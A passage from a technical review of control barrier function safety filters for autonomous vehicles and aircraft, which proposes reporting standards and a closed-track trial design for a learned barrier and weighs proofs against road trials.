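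At a steady 25 m/s, the barrier that accounts for lag requires a gap of about 76 metres, compared with 40 for Chen and colleagues' version without lag. A car with that lag could stop within about 54 metres if it braked fully, including the 1 metre they keep in reserve. The other 22 metres come from the barrier's design, and other drivers in Nashville traffic would soon fill them. Chen and colleagues have tested the filter only in simulation.

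Others are looking for less cautious designs. Chen, Voros and colleagues (2026) say barriers of this type are hard to design and warn that high-order CBFs, the usual alternative, may be invalid. They apply a newer "lag-compensating" barrier to lane-keeping. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) uses a high-order barrier to guarantee against collisions when the actuation delay has a known bound. Testing any of these on the Toyota's routes would show whether a better model reduces the violations that the simple one allowed.

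### More limits for aircraft

Singletary and colleagues suggest limits on pitch and angle of attack. Their model has no equation for angle of attack or airspeed, so they would first have to add variables to the simulation that runs at every step.

They also want the filter to avoid nearby aircraft, using an evasive manoeuvre as the backup. Unlike a geofence, another aircraft moves, and its pilot may turn the same way. Two jets flying at each other at 200 m/s each close a kilometre in two and a half seconds, and the filter's prediction of the other jet's path may be wrong. If both aircraft carry filters, each one's backup manoeuvre also changes what is safe for the other. Kushwaha and Biron similarly note that learned certificates do not extend directly from one machine to several that react to each other. A first test could use a simulated second aircraft, as the planners of the formation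 flight intended.

### Saying exactly what is claimed

Kim's proposals cost almost nothing. He asks researchers to do three things:

- State the set that they claim is safe, the range of conditions in which the claim holds, and whether it assumes continuous or stepwise control.
- Call a function a candidate until someone has shown that it is valid.
- Check that a permitted command exists throughout the claimed range under the real input limits.

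Under the two-second rule, for example, the Toyota's filter requires a deceleration (in m/s²) of half the closing speed (in m/s) on the edge of the safe set. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² can brake that hard only while the closing speed is at most 16 m/s. A claim in Kim's form would state that limit and that the filter acts twenty times a second, and it would call h a candidate until someone proves that the closing speed stays within the limit. A reader would then know that the claim doesn't cover a stationary lorry at the end of a freeway queue.

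The earlier trials also suggest that researchers should report the number of runs, how they chose the starting states, every human takeover, and every use of slack in the barrier condition. They should measure the outcome with an instrument that the filter does not use. Gunter and colleagues measured violations with the same radar that fed their filter, so a constant error in its distance readings would have gone unnoticed.

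The main obstacle is probably that following these rules might make a researcher's paper look weaker than competing papers. Journals could solve this by asking everyone for the same information.

### Tests that nobody seems to have run

| Missing test | Closest so far | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A learned certificate on a full-size vehicle | The MIT cars, where a network adjusted numbers inside a hand-written certificate | A barrier whose shape a network has learned |
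| Measured errors set against the bounds in the theorem | The truck's braking errors | The same for perception, and for a learned certificate |
| Deliberate faults and shifted conditions | NASA's F-15 with a frozen tail surface, under an adaptive controller | Weak brakes, late sensor data, rain or heavy loads, under a barrier filter |
| Long operation | About three hours of freeway driving in two studies | Months of use, with wear and changing weather |
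| Comparison with a simple limiter | Kim's naive rule, in simulation | The same vehicle, sensors and situations for both |
| Published failures | The truck's plain filter and the humanoid that walked into a bin | Routine publication of failed runs and abandoned designs |

Gunter and colleagues' road trial of a learned controller under a barrier filter does not fill the first row, because only the controller was learned. Car-following has been a target application for learned barrier methods for years. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues combined a barrier with a model learned by Gaussian processes and tested it on simulated car-following in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019).

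Long trials are more feasible than the existing studies suggest. According to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency*, the trial of learned cruise control on Interstate 24 used 100 Nissan Rogues over five days. If each car drove three hours a day, a similar trial of a barrier filter would produce 1,500 hours of driving. If there were no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate would be about one per 500 hours, compared with one per hour from the existing studies.

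The comparison with a limiter is the most likely to produce an unwelcome result. A barrier filter takes more work to design and justify than a rule that brakes at a fixed margin, and no road trial has yet shown what benefit the extra work brings.

### A track trial for a learned barrier

A single trial on a closed track could cover most of these tests. The design below is inferred from the results above and does not follow any published protocol. Its numbers are examples that a team would replace with its own measurements.

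The barrier function is h = D − 5 − N(v, a), with distances in metres. N is a small network that estimates the car's stopping distance from its speed and acceleration. The team trains it on recorded stops by the test car. A good engineer could write almost the same function by hand, which helps here because the right answer is known. With only three variables, the function can probably be checked by a verifier before anyone drives the car. If the function passes and the car still leaves its safe set, the network is probably not the cause, and the team can look at the brakes, sensors and timing.

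The property to be tested is that the car never comes within 1 metre of the vehicle ahead, provided it starts with h ≥ 0. The claim covers speeds up to 20 m/s on a straight, level, dry track, with one vehicle ahead that may stop abruptly but does not reverse. The team publishes this claim and its planned analysis before the first run.

To set the error bounds, the team next measures the car's braking in 299 hard stops that it did not use for training. If the weakest stop reaches 7.2 m/s², the team can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of stops under those conditions are weaker. The team then assumes braking of 7 m/s² in the proof, and a lag of 0.4 seconds, measured in the same way.

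Suppose the distance readings prove accurate to 0.5 metres and the speed readings to 0.2 m/s, and commands leave the computer at most 0.1 seconds after the measurement. At 20 m/s, the two errors and the delay can use up 0.5, 0.65 and 2 metres of the margin respectively, or about 3.2 metres in total. The 5 metres in the barrier therefore cover this and the 1-metre clearance, with a little to spare.

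The comparison is with two other filters that use the same car, sensors and 5-metre reserve. One is the barrier that Chen and colleagues designed by hand, with μ₁ = 5 and μ₂ = 1.25 to suit these brakes. The other is a limiter that does nothing until the car reaches its stopping distance and then brakes fully, much as the F-16's ground-collision system does.

| Filter | Closest following distance at a steady 20 m/s | Braking |
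|---|---|---|
| Simple limiter | 41 m | Late and full |
| Hand-designed barrier | 55 m | Gradual |
| Learned barrier, if training is nearly perfect | 41 m | Gradual |

The learned barrier is therefore worth using only if it lets the car follow more closely than the hand-designed barrier does and brakes more gently than the limiter. The team should test all three filters in the same situations so that it can compare them run by run.

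**The scenarios.** The vehicle ahead is a foam car on a low remote-controlled platform. A recording, as used for the truck, would be safer still, but it would leave out the radar. The nominal controller always asks for more speed. A computer draws each situation at random from a published list:

- the foam car stands still, drives slowly, or brakes at up to 8 m/s²;
- the test car starts at 5 to 20 m/s;
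- half of the runs start within 2 metres of the edge of the safe set, because a run that starts far away can miss an invalid barrier.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is at most 1 per cent, each filter must complete 299 runs without a failure. The team could instead plan for 473 runs and allow one failure. It has to choose beforehand, because adding runs after a failure until the figure looks right would invalidate the calculation. At five minutes per run, testing three filters 299 times each takes about 75 hours, or two weeks on the track.

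**Faults and shifted conditions.** The team runs these tests separately and does not count them towards the 1 per cent, because they break the stated conditions. They include a wet track, a fully loaded car, a radar that drops out for a second, and a foam car that cuts in close ahead. For each test, the team writes down the result it expects. If software limits the brakes to 5 m/s² and the car starts 41 metres from a standing target at 20 m/s, it should hit the target at about 8 m/s. A much worse result would mean that the team had misunderstood how the car behaves.

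**What counts as failure.** In the counted runs, any of these is a failure of the filter:

- the true distance, measured by a separate laser or satellite system, falls below 1 metre;
- the safety driver brakes or takes over;
- the filter finds no permitted command, or uses slack in the barrier condition.

If an error exceeds its bound, the guarantee has failed, even if the car stops in time. The team should report such failures separately because they show which assumption to fix. If the learned filter passes but does no better than the two simpler filters, the trial is still useful because it gives a good reason to use one of them instead.

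A pass would be a modest result. If drivers meet a situation this severe once in 1,000 hours, a 1 per cent failure probability means one failure in 100,000 hours, and that estimate holds only if real emergencies resemble the ones on the list. A pass would still be far stronger evidence than ten delivery-robot runs without a failure.

### Proofs first or trials first

Researchers differ on what should come next, although they don't seem to debate it directly. Kim wants future work to construct or verify safe sets explicitly. He warns that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next one. He is right that no number of trials proves forward invariance, but many engineers would be satisfied with a million trials without a failure, which would put the failure probability below about three in a million.

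A better argument for starting with proofs is that they make trials informative. When a car with an unproved barrier leaves its safe set, the barrier, the brakes or the radar may be at fault, and the team has to investigate all of them. A proof lets the team rule out the barrier. It also covers rare states that a test team would not think to arrange, and it still holds if the nominal controller changes, whereas hours of driving with the old controller may provide little evidence about the new one.

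The case for trials is based on the truck, whose filter worked in simulation but failed on the track. A stronger theorem about the same model would not have revealed the braking errors. Alan and colleagues argue that repeated design, testing and redesign on a demanding machine will turn barrier functions into a tool for practising engineers. On this view, theorists who wait for better proofs may spend years on minor disturbances and miss the important ones.

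Singletary and colleagues go too far when they add that an existing filter can protect trials of other new software "without additional safety risks". Their own filter sometimes let the jet lose speed quickly, and a pilot was there to take over. But a modest filter backed by a trusted safeguard lets people collect experience sooner.

Much of the disagreement over whether proofs or track trials should come first disappears when we compare the effort each takes. A desktop computer can often finish the proof for a certificate with up to four variables within an hour, while a serious track trial takes weeks and a crew, so there is little excuse for skipping the proof. The hand-designed barrier of Chen and colleagues already has its proof and now needs road testing. No current verifier can handle a large network that works from camera images, so insisting on a proof first would postpone trials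 indefinitely. Such a network should be tested on the track as an unproven candidate, with a simple limiter on its outputs.

A funder who could pay for only one kind of work should probably choose the trials. There are already many theorems about barrier functions but few measurements of how far real brakes and sensors depart from the theorems' assumptions, and theorists need those measurements too.
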